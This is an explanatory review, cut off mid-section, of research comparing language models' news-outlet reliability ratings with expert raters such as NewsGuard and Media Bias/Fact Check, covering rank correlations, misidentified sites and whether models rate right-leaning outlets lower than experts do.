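# How Language Models Rate the Reliability of News Outlets, and Why Right-Leaning Outlets Score Lower

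## What is a reliability rating of a news outlet, and who produces one?

A reliability rating is a score or label for how much readers can trust a news outlet as a whole to report accurately. Several organisations publish ratings for thousands of outlets, including the American companies NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media and the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Researchers have also begun to ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate outlets, and to compare the results with experts' ratings. Most of the models tested rate right-leaning outlets lower than the experts do.

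Chatbots and AI search engines now choose which sources to show people. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) puts their audience in the billions. A model that misjudges outlets, or misjudges those on one political side more, could change what many people read.

A reliability rating assesses a news outlet as a whole, while a fact-check assesses a single claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, gives each claim it checks one of six labels, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of judgment: PolitiFact's labels for the claims that models had to check, and NewsGuard's scores for the websites that the models cited. Because good outlets sometimes get stories wrong and bad ones publish plenty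 that is true, an outlet's rating is better understood as an estimate of how reliable its typical article is than as a judgment of any particular article.

Reliability also differs from leaning, which is an outlet's place on the left-right scale. Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, published an Ad Fontes comparison of the *Wall Street Journal* and the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. The podcast's average leaning is slightly closer to the political centre than the newspaper's, because its strongly right-biased and strongly left-biased episodes cancel out, but the newspaper scores far higher on reliability.

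### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard comes up more often in this research than any other rater. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, run the company. It employs about 50 journalists as analysts and rates more than 35,000 news sources in nine countries, which it estimates account for about 95% of the news people there read and share online. NewsGuard takes no money from the publishers it rates and earns its income from subscribers and from licensing its data to technology platforms, advertising companies, AI companies and researchers.

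Each score is the sum of nine pass-or-fail judgments. The table lists the points for each, taken from NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026. It also shows the marks that Nieman Lab (2018), a Harvard publication about journalism, found in Fox News's entry during NewsGuard's first year.

| Criterion | Points | Fox News, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | pass |
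| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | pass |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | fail |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | pass |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | pass |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | fail |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | pass |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 | fail |
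| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 | pass |

At today's weights, the three failures would lower Fox's score by 25 points, to 75. Nieman Lab found the result odd, since two of the three seemed to result from a poor "about" page. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, later relayed a report that Fox had lost 12.5 points and fallen below 60, NewsGuard's dividing line, for the first time. An outlet loses that many points for failing the criterion on news and opinion, for example. But a drop of 12.5 points from 75 would leave Fox at 62.5, so some of its other marks must also have changed in the meantime.

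NewsGuard used to give sites a green mark if they scored at least 60 and a red mark if they scored lower. Its *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the score instead, and the company now attaches a phrase to each range: "High Credibility" for a full 100, "Generally Credible" from 75, "Credible with Exceptions" from 60, "Proceed with Caution" from 40 and "Proceed with Maximum Caution" below that. NewsGuard still uses 60 as a threshold in its descriptions, calling sites in both ranges below it unreliable.

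NewsGuard considers a claim false when clear, credible evidence contradicts it, so that a reasonable, careful person would be unlikely to make it. This standard applies to factual statements in opinion pieces, but not to the opinions themselves. An outlet with an agenda can pass the criterion on news and opinion if it prominently discloses that agenda to readers. An outlet therefore loses no points simply for having a political leaning, but it can lose 12.5 points for hiding one.

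Failing the first criterion is one of the listed reasons for failing the second. An outlet that fails both but passes everything else scores exactly 60, which still meets the threshold, and any further failure puts it below. An outlet that passes the first five criteria but discloses nothing about its owners, editors, writers or advertising still gets 75. NewsGuard concedes that all-or-nothing marks can make scores less precise, but argues that partial credit is not feasible when many people rate thousands of sites.

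Before publishing a rating, an analyst drafts an explanation, which NewsGuard calls a Nutrition Label, and contacts the publisher about any criterion the site seems likely to fail. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the draft. The company aims to revisit every site once a year. Publishers sometimes persuade NewsGuard to change its findings. Nieman Lab reported that after a *Daily Mail* executive objected, NewsGuard withdrew its findings that the paper's website repeatedly published false content and ran deceptive headlines. Those two criteria are now worth a combined 32 points, so a site's score can depend heavily on how an analyst weighs a few bad articles against a very large output. Some critics reject the whole scheme. Capital Research Center's *NewsGuard and Uncle Sam* calls the labels "pure nonsense".

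### The other raters

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) lists 9,850 active sources, according to its *About This Data*. Its *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, requires a reviewer to read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, then give the outlet a penalty score from 0 to 10 in each of four categories. Failed fact checks over the past five years make up 40% of the result, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. The weighted average determines the outlet's label for factual reporting, from "Very High" to "Very Low".

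MBFC also publishes a separate credibility rating, which depends partly on political leaning. An outlet earns up to 4 points for factual reporting. It earns another 3 if it is near the political centre, 2 if it is left-center or right-center, and only 1 if MBFC classes it as plainly left or right. The remaining points come from traffic and age. Suppose two young outlets have medium traffic and the same "High" label for factual reporting. The centrist one gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and counts as highly credible, while the partisan one gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and counts as medium. The rule treats left and right alike, but a researcher who uses this rating as the expert benchmark also adopts its penalty for partisanship, which is much smaller in the factual reporting label.

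Ad Fontes rates outlets by scoring individual articles. Three analysts, one each from the left, the centre and the right, score an article separately, then compare their scores and adjust them if needed. The average becomes the article's score. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* reports a total of more than 94,600 articles and shows from over 4,770 sources. Reliability runs from 0 to 64, and Ad Fontes Media's *FactCheck.org Bias and Reliability* describes anything above 36 as generally good. Ad Fontes gives poor articles extra weight, which lowers an outlet's overall score. As Poynter (2021) pointed out, Ad Fontes does not explicitly rate editorial standards, such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes.

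Professional fact-checkers, who usually check individual claims, have also compiled lists of outlets. One fact-checking organisation, Science Feedback, combines other raters' existing judgments. Its *Consensus Credibility Scores* converts them to a common scale from 0 to 1, which also requires some judgment. For example, the French magazine *Courrier International* describes its sources in words, so an analyst scored them 0.75 by default and 1 where the description suggested a newspaper of record.

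Researchers often merge several such lists. Yang and Menczer took their expert ratings from an aggregate that Lin and colleagues built from six: NewsGuard, Ad Fontes, MBFC, the Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources, and two lists by professional fact-checkers and researchers. Lin and colleagues found the six highly consistent. That agreement is a little less reassuring than it sounds because, as Hearing Voices explains, the Iffy Index is compiled from MBFC's ratings.

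### How researchers measure leaning

One way to place an outlet is to look at who shares it. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, matched Twitter accounts to American voter registration records and compared how many registered Democrats and Republicans had posted links to each domain, the web address that stands for an outlet in these studies. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, did the same with more than 1.5 million accounts and posts from 2011 to 2022, and scored over 129,000 domains. Their formula is short:

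score = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the share of the panel's Republicans who posted a link to the domain, and d is the share of its Democrats who did. The score runs from −1 for a domain shared only by Democrats to +1 for one shared only by Republicans. CNN's score is −0.132, so if the two groups were the same size, about 77 Republicans would have shared it for every 100 Democrats.

Such a score describes an outlet's audience. The Oklahoma City station news9.com scores +0.297 and wickedlocal.com, a local news site in the Boston area, scores −0.387, and at least part of that difference presumably reflects where their readers live. A score of zero means that the two parties' users share the domain at equal rates, not that the outlet is neutral.

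A second method is to have people rate the content. AllSides, an American company that rates leaning only, uses panels of six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, and also surveys the public, who rate articles without knowing who published them. AllSides' *Fact Check Bias Chart* (2023) states that its ratings do not reflect accuracy or credibility. The panels and the public can disagree sharply. In an AllSides survey of 761 people in December 2024, respondents put the technology magazine *WIRED* in the centre, at −0.31. AllSides' reviewers, who concentrated on the magazine's political coverage, then judged it Left, and the company settled on a rating of −4.07.

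The third method is content coding, in which trained raters score an outlet's output in fixed categories. Ad Fontes does this article by article. MBFC bases 35% of its bias score on the economic views an outlet promotes, 35% on its social views, and 15% each on the balance of its news reporting and the slant of its editorials.

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, is an example of how much these placements can differ. The figures below come from AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026), the December 2024 survey, Media Bias/Fact Check's *Associated Press (AP News)* and Ad Fontes Media's *AP*.

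| Rater and method | AP's score | Scale | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, overall rating, May 2026 | −2.93 | −6 to +6 | Lean Left |
| AllSides, blind survey | −2.03 | −9 to +9 | Lean Left |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, content coding | −2.1 | −10 to +10 | Left-Center |
| Ad Fontes Media, article panels | −2.59 | −42 to +42 | Middle |

The scores look similar but mean quite different things. AllSides places AP about halfway from the center to the left end of its scale, MBFC about a fifth of the way, and Ad Fontes about a sixteenth. AP's AllSides score is also close to −3.00, where its label would change to "Left". AllSides (2026) moved the political site *The Bulwark* from Lean Right to Left after a single review, so a study that relied on the old label would have counted it among the right-leaning outlets.

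### Comparing two raters

The raters use different scales, so researchers usually compare the order in which they put the outlets. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exactly the reverse. Take five invented outlets, with an expert's scores out of 100 and a model's ratings from 0 to 1:

| Outlet | Expert's score | Expert's rank | Model's rating | Model's rank | Difference in rank, squared |
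|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 87.5 | 2 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 75 | 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 57 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n outlets and no ties, ρ is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), which here gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Subtracting 0.1 from every one of the model's ratings leaves ρ at 0.7, because the order does not change. So ρ cannot reveal that a model rates every outlet lower than the experts do. It also does not show which outlets the model ranks differently. Here the model has marked down B, an outlet the expert rates highly, and ρ would be 0.7 whether B leaned left or right, so finding a political gap requires a separate comparison.

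Yang and colleagues compared their Twitter scores with other measures of outlets' political leaning. The correlation was 0.94 with scores from Facebook audiences, 0.77 with MBFC's bias labels, 0.74 with AllSides and 0.49 with ratings by paid online workers. Audience measures thus agree more closely with each other than with people's judgments of the outlets.

### The basic experiment

In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They told each model that its job was to determine the credibility of websites, then gave it one domain and asked for a rating from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), with a short explanation. The model was to answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

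The model sees no article, headline or "about" page, so its answer has to come from its training data (the text it learned from) and what it infers from the name. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave reuters.com a score of 1.0 and explained that Reuters is a well-established agency known for accurate and unbiased reporting. The other eight models all gave Reuters more than 0.9.

Yang and Menczer repeated this for 7,523 domains with expert ratings and used ρ to compare the two sets of scores. They chose ρ because counting right and wrong answers would have required an arbitrary cut-off between reliable and unreliable outlets. For 2,683 of the domains, they also had political leaning scores from Robertson and colleagues. They reran the experiment on these domains with a role prompt, an extra line in which they told the model that it identifies as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican.

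## How closely do model ratings agree with expert ratings?

Across thousands of news sites, language models agree only moderately with experts, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5. On short lists of famous outlets, the correlation can rise above 0.8. Models identify most of the sites experts consider unreliable, but some also reject about a third of the sites experts trust. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and the one direct test of a 2026 model shows little sign of improvement.

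### Ratings of thousands of domains

Yang and Menczer ran the broadest comparison. They began with the 11,520 websites in Lin and colleagues' aggregate of six expert lists. To remove dead sites, they kept only the 7,523 that also appeared in a ranking of the world's 5.5 million most popular websites. All nine models rated 3,077 of these. For each of the others, at least one model answered that it had no knowledge of the site.

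On the 3,077 shared domains, the correlation (ρ) between a model's ratings and the experts' averaged 0.50. The table also gives ρ for all the domains each model rated, and each model's rating of the site aldf.com.

| Model | ρ with experts, shared domains | ρ with experts, all domains the model rated | Rating of aldf.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.62 | none |
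| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | none |
| o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.52 | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

Under standard statistical assumptions, a model with a ρ of 0.5 agrees with the experts about which of two randomly chosen outlets is more reliable roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. At a ρ of 0.8, they agree about four times in five. Expert organisations come close to that level with each other. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, cite a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings, which Lin and colleagues calculated with a slightly different measure. Disagreement among experts is therefore too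 small to explain the models' disagreement with them.

The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts, with an average ρ of 0.79 between models. Even the two that agreed least, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, had a ρ of 0.60, higher than any model's ρ with the experts on the same domains. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from much of the same text.

This limits what anyone could gain by pooling the models' answers. Averaging cancels out errors that different raters make independently, but not errors that they share. If each of nine raters has a correlation of 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 with each of the others, their average rank has a correlation with the experts of

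0.50 × √(9 / (1 + 8 × 0.79)) ≈ 0.55

GPT-4o reached that figure alone.

Bigger models did not reliably agree more closely with experts. Agreement rose with size among the Llama models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than the smaller Flash. The older GPT-3.5, which Yang and Menczer tested separately, scored 0.50, the same as the average of the nine newer models. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem in steps before answering, tied for last. Yang and Menczer concluded that more capable models will not necessarily be better at this task.

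### Refusals and mistaken identity

Yang and Menczer found that larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller models from the same company, and that all the models declined more often for less popular sites. The Llama models rated a larger share of the sites than OpenAI's or Google's models did.

To check whether the models had identified the sites correctly, the researchers read all nine models' answers for 200 randomly chosen sites. They counted the clear errors, in which a model either confused the site with another organisation or failed to identify it but rated it anyway. Smaller models made more of these errors than larger ones in the same family, and o1-mini made the most. So part of the smaller models' wider coverage consists of ratings for sites they misidentified or could not identify.

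The site aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and rated it 0.8 or higher. These five included all three Llamas, so the largest Llama made the same mistake as the smallest. o1-mini attributed the site to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. The other three models gave no rating, and none of the nine identified the site correctly.

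Eldifrawi and colleagues found more elaborate inventions when they asked two somewhat newer models about obscure sites. Google's Gemma 3 gave a medium rating to gooddaytemple.com, which it described as an established Californian charity with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. The researchers judged this justification to be false information. Gemma gave a high rating to quantisophy.com, which it described as the work of a financial analyst with a doctorate in theoretical physics. MBFC rates both sites as low in credibility.

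Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com low, which matches MBFC's rating, but explained that it could find no information about the site. A model that gives low ratings to sites it does not recognise will often agree with the experts, because many obscure sites are unreliable. It will also underrate reliable small outlets, and a correlation coefficient does not show whether the model agreed with the experts because it knew about an outlet or because it guessed correctly.

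Models sometimes decline to rate famous outlets too. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models about 47 well-known American and German outlets. OpenAI's GPT-OSS at first declined to answer about 9% of the prompts. The stated reason was sometimes a lack of knowledge, while other refusals seemed to come from safety training. When the researchers repeated the questions, the model answered most of them, and it declined every time in only five cases.

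### Sorting outlets into reliable and unreliable

A correlation measures agreement across the whole range of outlets, but someone building a filter may only care whether a model can tell good sites from bad ones. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested this with six models: Llama 4 Maverick and the older Llama 3.1 405B (both from Meta), GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google), Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They gave each model the text of an outlet's home page and asked it to label the outlet "reliable" or "unreliable", without defining either word. The final sample had 2,286 English-language outlets with a national or international focus. NewsGuard considered 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

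The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets but did less well on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of these and GPT-4o mini 32%, or about 380 outlets that met NewsGuard's standard. The other four models rejected substantially fewer. Loru and colleagues suggest that a home page may not show some of what NewsGuard looks for, such as how an outlet corrects its errors or who owns it. The rejected outlets also leaned right more often than chance would explain.

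High rejection rates for reliable outlets matter more outside the experiment, where unreliable outlets are less common than in this sample, which was almost half unreliable. If only 10 of 100 outlets are unreliable, a model might catch 9 of them but reject 32% of the 90 reliable ones. A filter built on that model would remove about 38 outlets, about 29 of them reliable.

Loru and colleagues also compared the labels with MBFC's credibility ratings for 916 of the outlets. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets that MBFC rated high or low. They diverged on those rated "medium". Llama 4 Maverick labeled 77% of these unreliable, and GPT-4o mini labeled 75% unreliable. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study with three models, Llama 3.1 labeled 66% of the medium outlets unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable.

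None of these answers is clearly wrong. The models had only two labels for a three-level rating, so each had to fit the middle group into those two labels. That group is also mixed, because MBFC penalizes partisanship and can give a factually strong partisan outlet the same rating as a centrist one with a weaker record. The results do show that models differ in strictness, and that someone who switches models may get a very different list of acceptable sources.

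The models reached most of their agreement with NewsGuard without seeing the home page. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address and compared F1 scores. F1 combines the share of sites in a category that the model finds with the share of sites it puts in that category that belong there. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the home page and 0.79 with it, while Gemini scored 0.78 without it and 0.86 with it.

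Giving the model more to read did not stop it from rejecting reliable outlets either. In a second experiment, Loru and colleagues built software agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents chose five criteria from a list of six, fetched an outlet's home page and up to two articles, scored the outlet on each criterion and gave a verdict. Across 27 Italian outlets, they identified every one that NewsGuard considered unreliable but again struggled to recognize the reliable ones. Fifty volunteers without special training followed the same steps, and their verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the volunteers accepted. With only 27 outlets, the exact percentages mean little, but the errors ran in the same direction as in the larger experiment.

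### Well-known outlets

Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much closer agreement. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on outlets well known enough to appear in public opinion surveys. The 27 American outlets included Reuters, CNN, Fox News and Breitbart. The 20 German outlets included *Der Spiegel*, the tabloid *Bild* and the far-right magazine *Compact*. They asked the models about each outlet's factual reporting and compared the answers with MBFC's labels. For the American outlets, ρ was 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.80 to 0.81 for the other two models. For the German outlets, it was 0.86 for Mixtral and about 0.92 for the others.

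Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar correlation using images of news articles. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on articles about neutral subjects, changing only the outlet's name at the top. They asked the model whether this was a credible news source and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The model's ranking of eight outlets had a ρ of 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, but with so few outlets, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. The model ranked *The New York Times* first and the *National Enquirer* last. It placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, whereas MBFC rates the *Mirror* higher.

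Models can disagree with experts even about outlets that are popular in their own country. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) asked nine models to rate the country's 20 most popular outlets and compared the ratings with the opinions of journalism experts. The models' average ρ was 0.45 with the experts and 0.72 with each other. As in the American data, larger models often declined to rate outlets, and smaller ones were more prone to make things up. With only 20 outlets, chance could have affected these correlations considerably. For a single model with a ρ of 0.45, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.75. Still, the pattern is very close to what Yang and Menczer found across thousands of sites.

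### Why the figures differ so much

The studies by Yang and Menczer and Wenzel Neves and colleagues differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Yang and Menczer | Wenzel Neves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 7,523, many of them obscure | 47, nearly all famous |
| What the model saw | Web address | Name and country |
| Scale for the answer | 0 to 1 | MBFC's own six labels |
| Answers per outlet | 1 | 40, averaged |
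| Benchmark | Aggregate of six expert lists | MBFC's factual reporting label |
| ρ with experts | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 0.93 |

Some of these differences probably matter little. With 27 outlets, a ρ of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.9, which lies above all of Yang and Menczer's figures for the shared domains, so chance does not explain the gap. Averaging 40 answers should not help much, since the models usually repeated their answers. When asked the same question ten times, Mixtral gave its most common answer 98% of the time, and GPT-OSS, the least consistent model, did so 87% of the time. Wenzel Neves and colleagues also varied the wording of the question and asked it in English and German, but this had little effect on accuracy.

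Yang and Menczer divided their domains into ten groups by popularity and found no clear link between popularity and agreement with the experts. This counts against the simple explanation that models agree more with experts about famous outlets, such as CNN, because they have read more about them. Fame could still have an effect at the very top, since each group had about 750 domains and even the most popular group included many that are not household names. The Bangladeshi outlets suggest that the number of readers may not be what matters. An outlet can have millions of readers even if the text that models learn from contains little about it, particularly about its reliability.

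A second reason is that correlations tend to be higher when the outlets being ranked are very different. For the invented outlets A to E, ρ was 0.7, and the expert and the model agreed that A was best and E worst. If we remove those two, ρ falls to −0.5, although no rating has changed. Liao and Cao's eight outlets were four highly regarded news organisations and four tabloids, which is close to the easiest possible test. Wenzel Neves and colleagues' list also had clear contrasts, such as Reuters and *Compact*. And with only six labels, a model did not have to rank the many outlets that MBFC labels "High" against each other.

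The same effect may explain why seven of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study agreed with the experts less closely on the 3,077 domains that all nine recognised than on the larger set that each had rated. One would expect the opposite, and a likely reason for the result is that the shared domains were more alike in quality, though Yang and Menczer did not test this.

Names also help. A model that reads "Zeit from Germany" is unlikely to confuse the newspaper with something else, whereas a site is easier to misidentify from an address such as aldf.com. Such mistakes would affect obscure sites most.

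The effect of the choice of benchmark is harder to assess. Wenzel Neves and colleagues gave the models MBFC's own labels and compared the answers with MBFC's published ratings, which the models may have seen in training. GPT-OSS named MBFC in 88 of its explanations. A model that had memorised those ratings would do very well on this test and somewhat less well against another rater. But the expert lists are so similar that the choice of list alone could hardly lower ρ from above 0.8 to 0.5. Agreement was low with the Bangladeshi experts, who gave their ratings for the study itself, so no model could have memorised them.

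The mix of outlets is probably the main reason for the difference, with mistaken identity and memorised ratings adding to it. To confirm this, researchers would have to give the same model the same outlets and change one part of the design at a time. They would also need to report results for each expert list. Two of the six lists behind Yang and Menczer's benchmark came from professional fact-checkers and researchers, but they published only one figure for the aggregate, so it is unclear whether models agree more with fact-checkers or with commercial raters.

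How strong the agreement looks also depends on how researchers report it. Yang and Menczer note that Williams and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 on the same set of domains and found it 78% accurate at identifying unreliable ones. In Yang and Menczer's own test, GPT-3.5 had a ρ of 0.50. The 78% figure looks much better because the model only had to put each site on the correct side of a cutoff. Loru and colleagues' high detection rates are compatible with a moderate ρ for the same reason.

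### Tests of newer models

The developers of the models in these studies have since released several generations of stronger ones. Yang and Menczer used versions from 2024. The newest model in Loru and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025, and the newest in Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS, came out in August 2025.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 300 domains, 100 from each of MBFC's three credibility levels, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Given each domain's name and up to five of its articles, the model chose the right level for 59%. On a subset of 60 domains, where it had to rely on its own knowledge, it was right for 56%. Half of those 60 sites had appeared only after December 2024, so the model may have known little about them.

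These percentages cannot be converted into a ρ, and they may hide the same weakness that Loru and colleagues found in older models. A model that got 90% of the high and low sites right but misclassified every medium one would score 60% on a balanced sample like this one. Eldifrawi and colleagues do not say which levels GPT-5.5 got wrong.

The researchers' own system did far better on the same task. It used Llama 3.3, an older model, to check each article for false claims, political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, without knowing which site had published it. A simple classifier then combined the results, giving more weight to recent articles. The system matched MBFC's level for 88% of the domains in the main test and 92% of the 60. The comparison favors the system, because the researchers trained the classifier on MBFC's ratings of other sites and gave GPT-5.5 no such examples.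 The system also needs enough articles from each site. It made no mistakes on sites with eight or more, but it rated Fox News highly credible, while MBFC rates it low, because the only Fox article in the sample was neutral and accurate.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, less directly. The researchers asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news source had given a different number, and asked again. A model that uses what it has learned about sources should change its answer more when experts consider the source reliable. The researchers chose 132 sources, evenly divided between more and less reliable ones at three levels of popularity, and took their reliability scores from the same aggregate that Yang and Menczer used. The models were close to chance at telling more reliable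 sources from less reliable ones, and larger and newer models did no better.

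## Do models rate right-leaning outlets lower than experts do?

Most of the models tested rate right-leaning outlets lower than experts do. In Yang and Menczer's study, seven of nine models favoured left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones, relative to the experts' ratings. In Loru and colleagues' study, models wrongly rejected reliable outlets more often when the outlets leaned right. Neither paper gives the size of the difference in its text, and both methods can produce a gap even if a model doesn't use an outlet's politics to rate it.

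### The raw gap and the gap relative to experts

Suppose experts give left-leaning outlets an average rating of 0.75 and right-leaning outlets 0.55, while a model gives the same groups 0.80 and 0.55. The model's raw gap, the difference between its two averages, is 0.25. The experts' gap is 0.20, so the model's gap relative to experts is 0.05. A model that copied the experts' ratings would still have a raw gap of 0.20.

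Experts also tend to rate right-leaning outlets lower. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025), a study of search results and LGBTIQ+ polarization, breaks down NewsGuard's scores by political orientation. Outlets of every orientation cover the whole range of scores, but right-leaning ones tend to score lower. Any model that agrees with NewsGuard should therefore show a raw gap between left and right.

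Some of the more recent evidence doesn't compare models with experts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played an experienced independent journalist and ranked two outlets at a time by their journalistic standards. The prompt identified each outlet by its name or by another detail, such as its website, social media handle or number of followers. The models ranked left-leaning and centrist outlets higher than right-leaning ones, but experts might have ranked the same pairs the same way.

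Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared models' and experts' ratings with the public's. They used a YouGov survey of how much Americans trust 27 outlets, and asked the models to rate the outlets on the survey's scale. The table shows the rank correlations (ρ) with each political group's answers.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC's experts | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
| Mixtral | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
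| Llama 3.3 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

The models' ratings were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but so were the experts', and by a wider margin. The experts' negative correlation with Republicans did not reach the study's threshold for significance. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning on this task because they agree with experts, not because they have a political stance of their own. That could explain why models rate right-leaning outlets lower than left-leaning ones, but a rank correlation cannot show whether they rate right-leaning outlets lower than the experts do.

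### Yang and Menczer's test

Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each outlet from the model's, so an outlet that the model rated 0.7 and the experts rated 0.6 had a difference of +0.1. They divided the 2,683 outlets with leaning scores from Robertson and colleagues into left-leaning and right-leaning, and used a t-test to compare the average difference in the two groups. A model that rated every outlet 0.1 lower than the experts did would show no gap between the groups, because both averages would be lowered equally.

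With the default prompt, which did not mention politics, seven models gave left-leaning outlets significantly higher credibility scores, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant difference. The claim in the paper's abstract that all nine models have a liberal bias is therefore too strong. In an earlier version of the paper, which Yang and Menczer posted in August 2024, the gap was significant for all eight models tested except GPT-4.

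How big are these gaps? The paper mostly expresses them as t-statistics, which do not answer that question. A t-statistic divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance:

t = gap / (s × √(1/L + 1/R))

Here s is the typical spread of the scores within each group, and L and R are the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. With groups this large, a t of about 2 counts as significant. The standard error shrinks as the number of outlets grows, so a tiny gap can be highly significant in a large enough sample.

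Yang and Menczer show the sizes of the gaps only in charts, without the averages. They mark GPT-4o mini's default gap as significant at the 5% level, but with this many outlets even a small gap could be significant. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the 2,683 outlets divide evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.008, and a gap of about 0.015 would be enough. That is 1.5 points on a 100-point scale like NewsGuard's, where the least important of the nine criteria is worth 5. The actual gaps may be several times larger. Anyone can calculate the averages from the ratings Yang and Menczer have released, and readers need them to judge whether the bias matters.

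Either of the two exceptions, GPT-4 and o1-mini, might have a gap that the test was too weak to detect. For a true gap of 0.02, the same formula gives a significant t of about 2.6 if a model rates all 2,683 outlets, but a t of 1.6, which is not significant, if it rates only 1,000. GPT-4 is one of the larger models, which declined to rate sites more often. o1-mini made frequent identification errors, which increase the spread of its scores and so also lower t.

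Seven out of nine is also weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. The models agreed closely with one another, and all nine tests used the same outlets, expert ratings and leaning scores. If the experts had overrated a group of right-leaning outlets, for example, every model would probably have appeared to underrate them. The agreement between companies does show that the result does not come from a peculiarity of one developer's training. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps.

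An average can also hide exceptions. The model in Liao and Cao's study, for example, rated the right-leaning *Daily Mail* more favourably than MBFC does. Liao and Cao describe MBFC as a contested standard centred on the English-speaking world, and they treat agreement with it as agreement with one professional standard, without assuming that MBFC is right about any particular outlet. Likewise, each gap in this section shows only that a model and the experts disagree, and deciding which is right requires other evidence.

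### Loru and colleagues' error test

Loru and colleagues tested whether six models' errors were spread evenly across the political spectrum. The models had labelled 2,286 outlets reliable or unreliable. The researchers sorted these outlets into six groups by NewsGuard's orientation label (left, centre or right) and its verdict (reliable or unreliable). Because the smallest group had 40 outlets, they drew 40 at random from each group, calculated the share that each model had mislabelled, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

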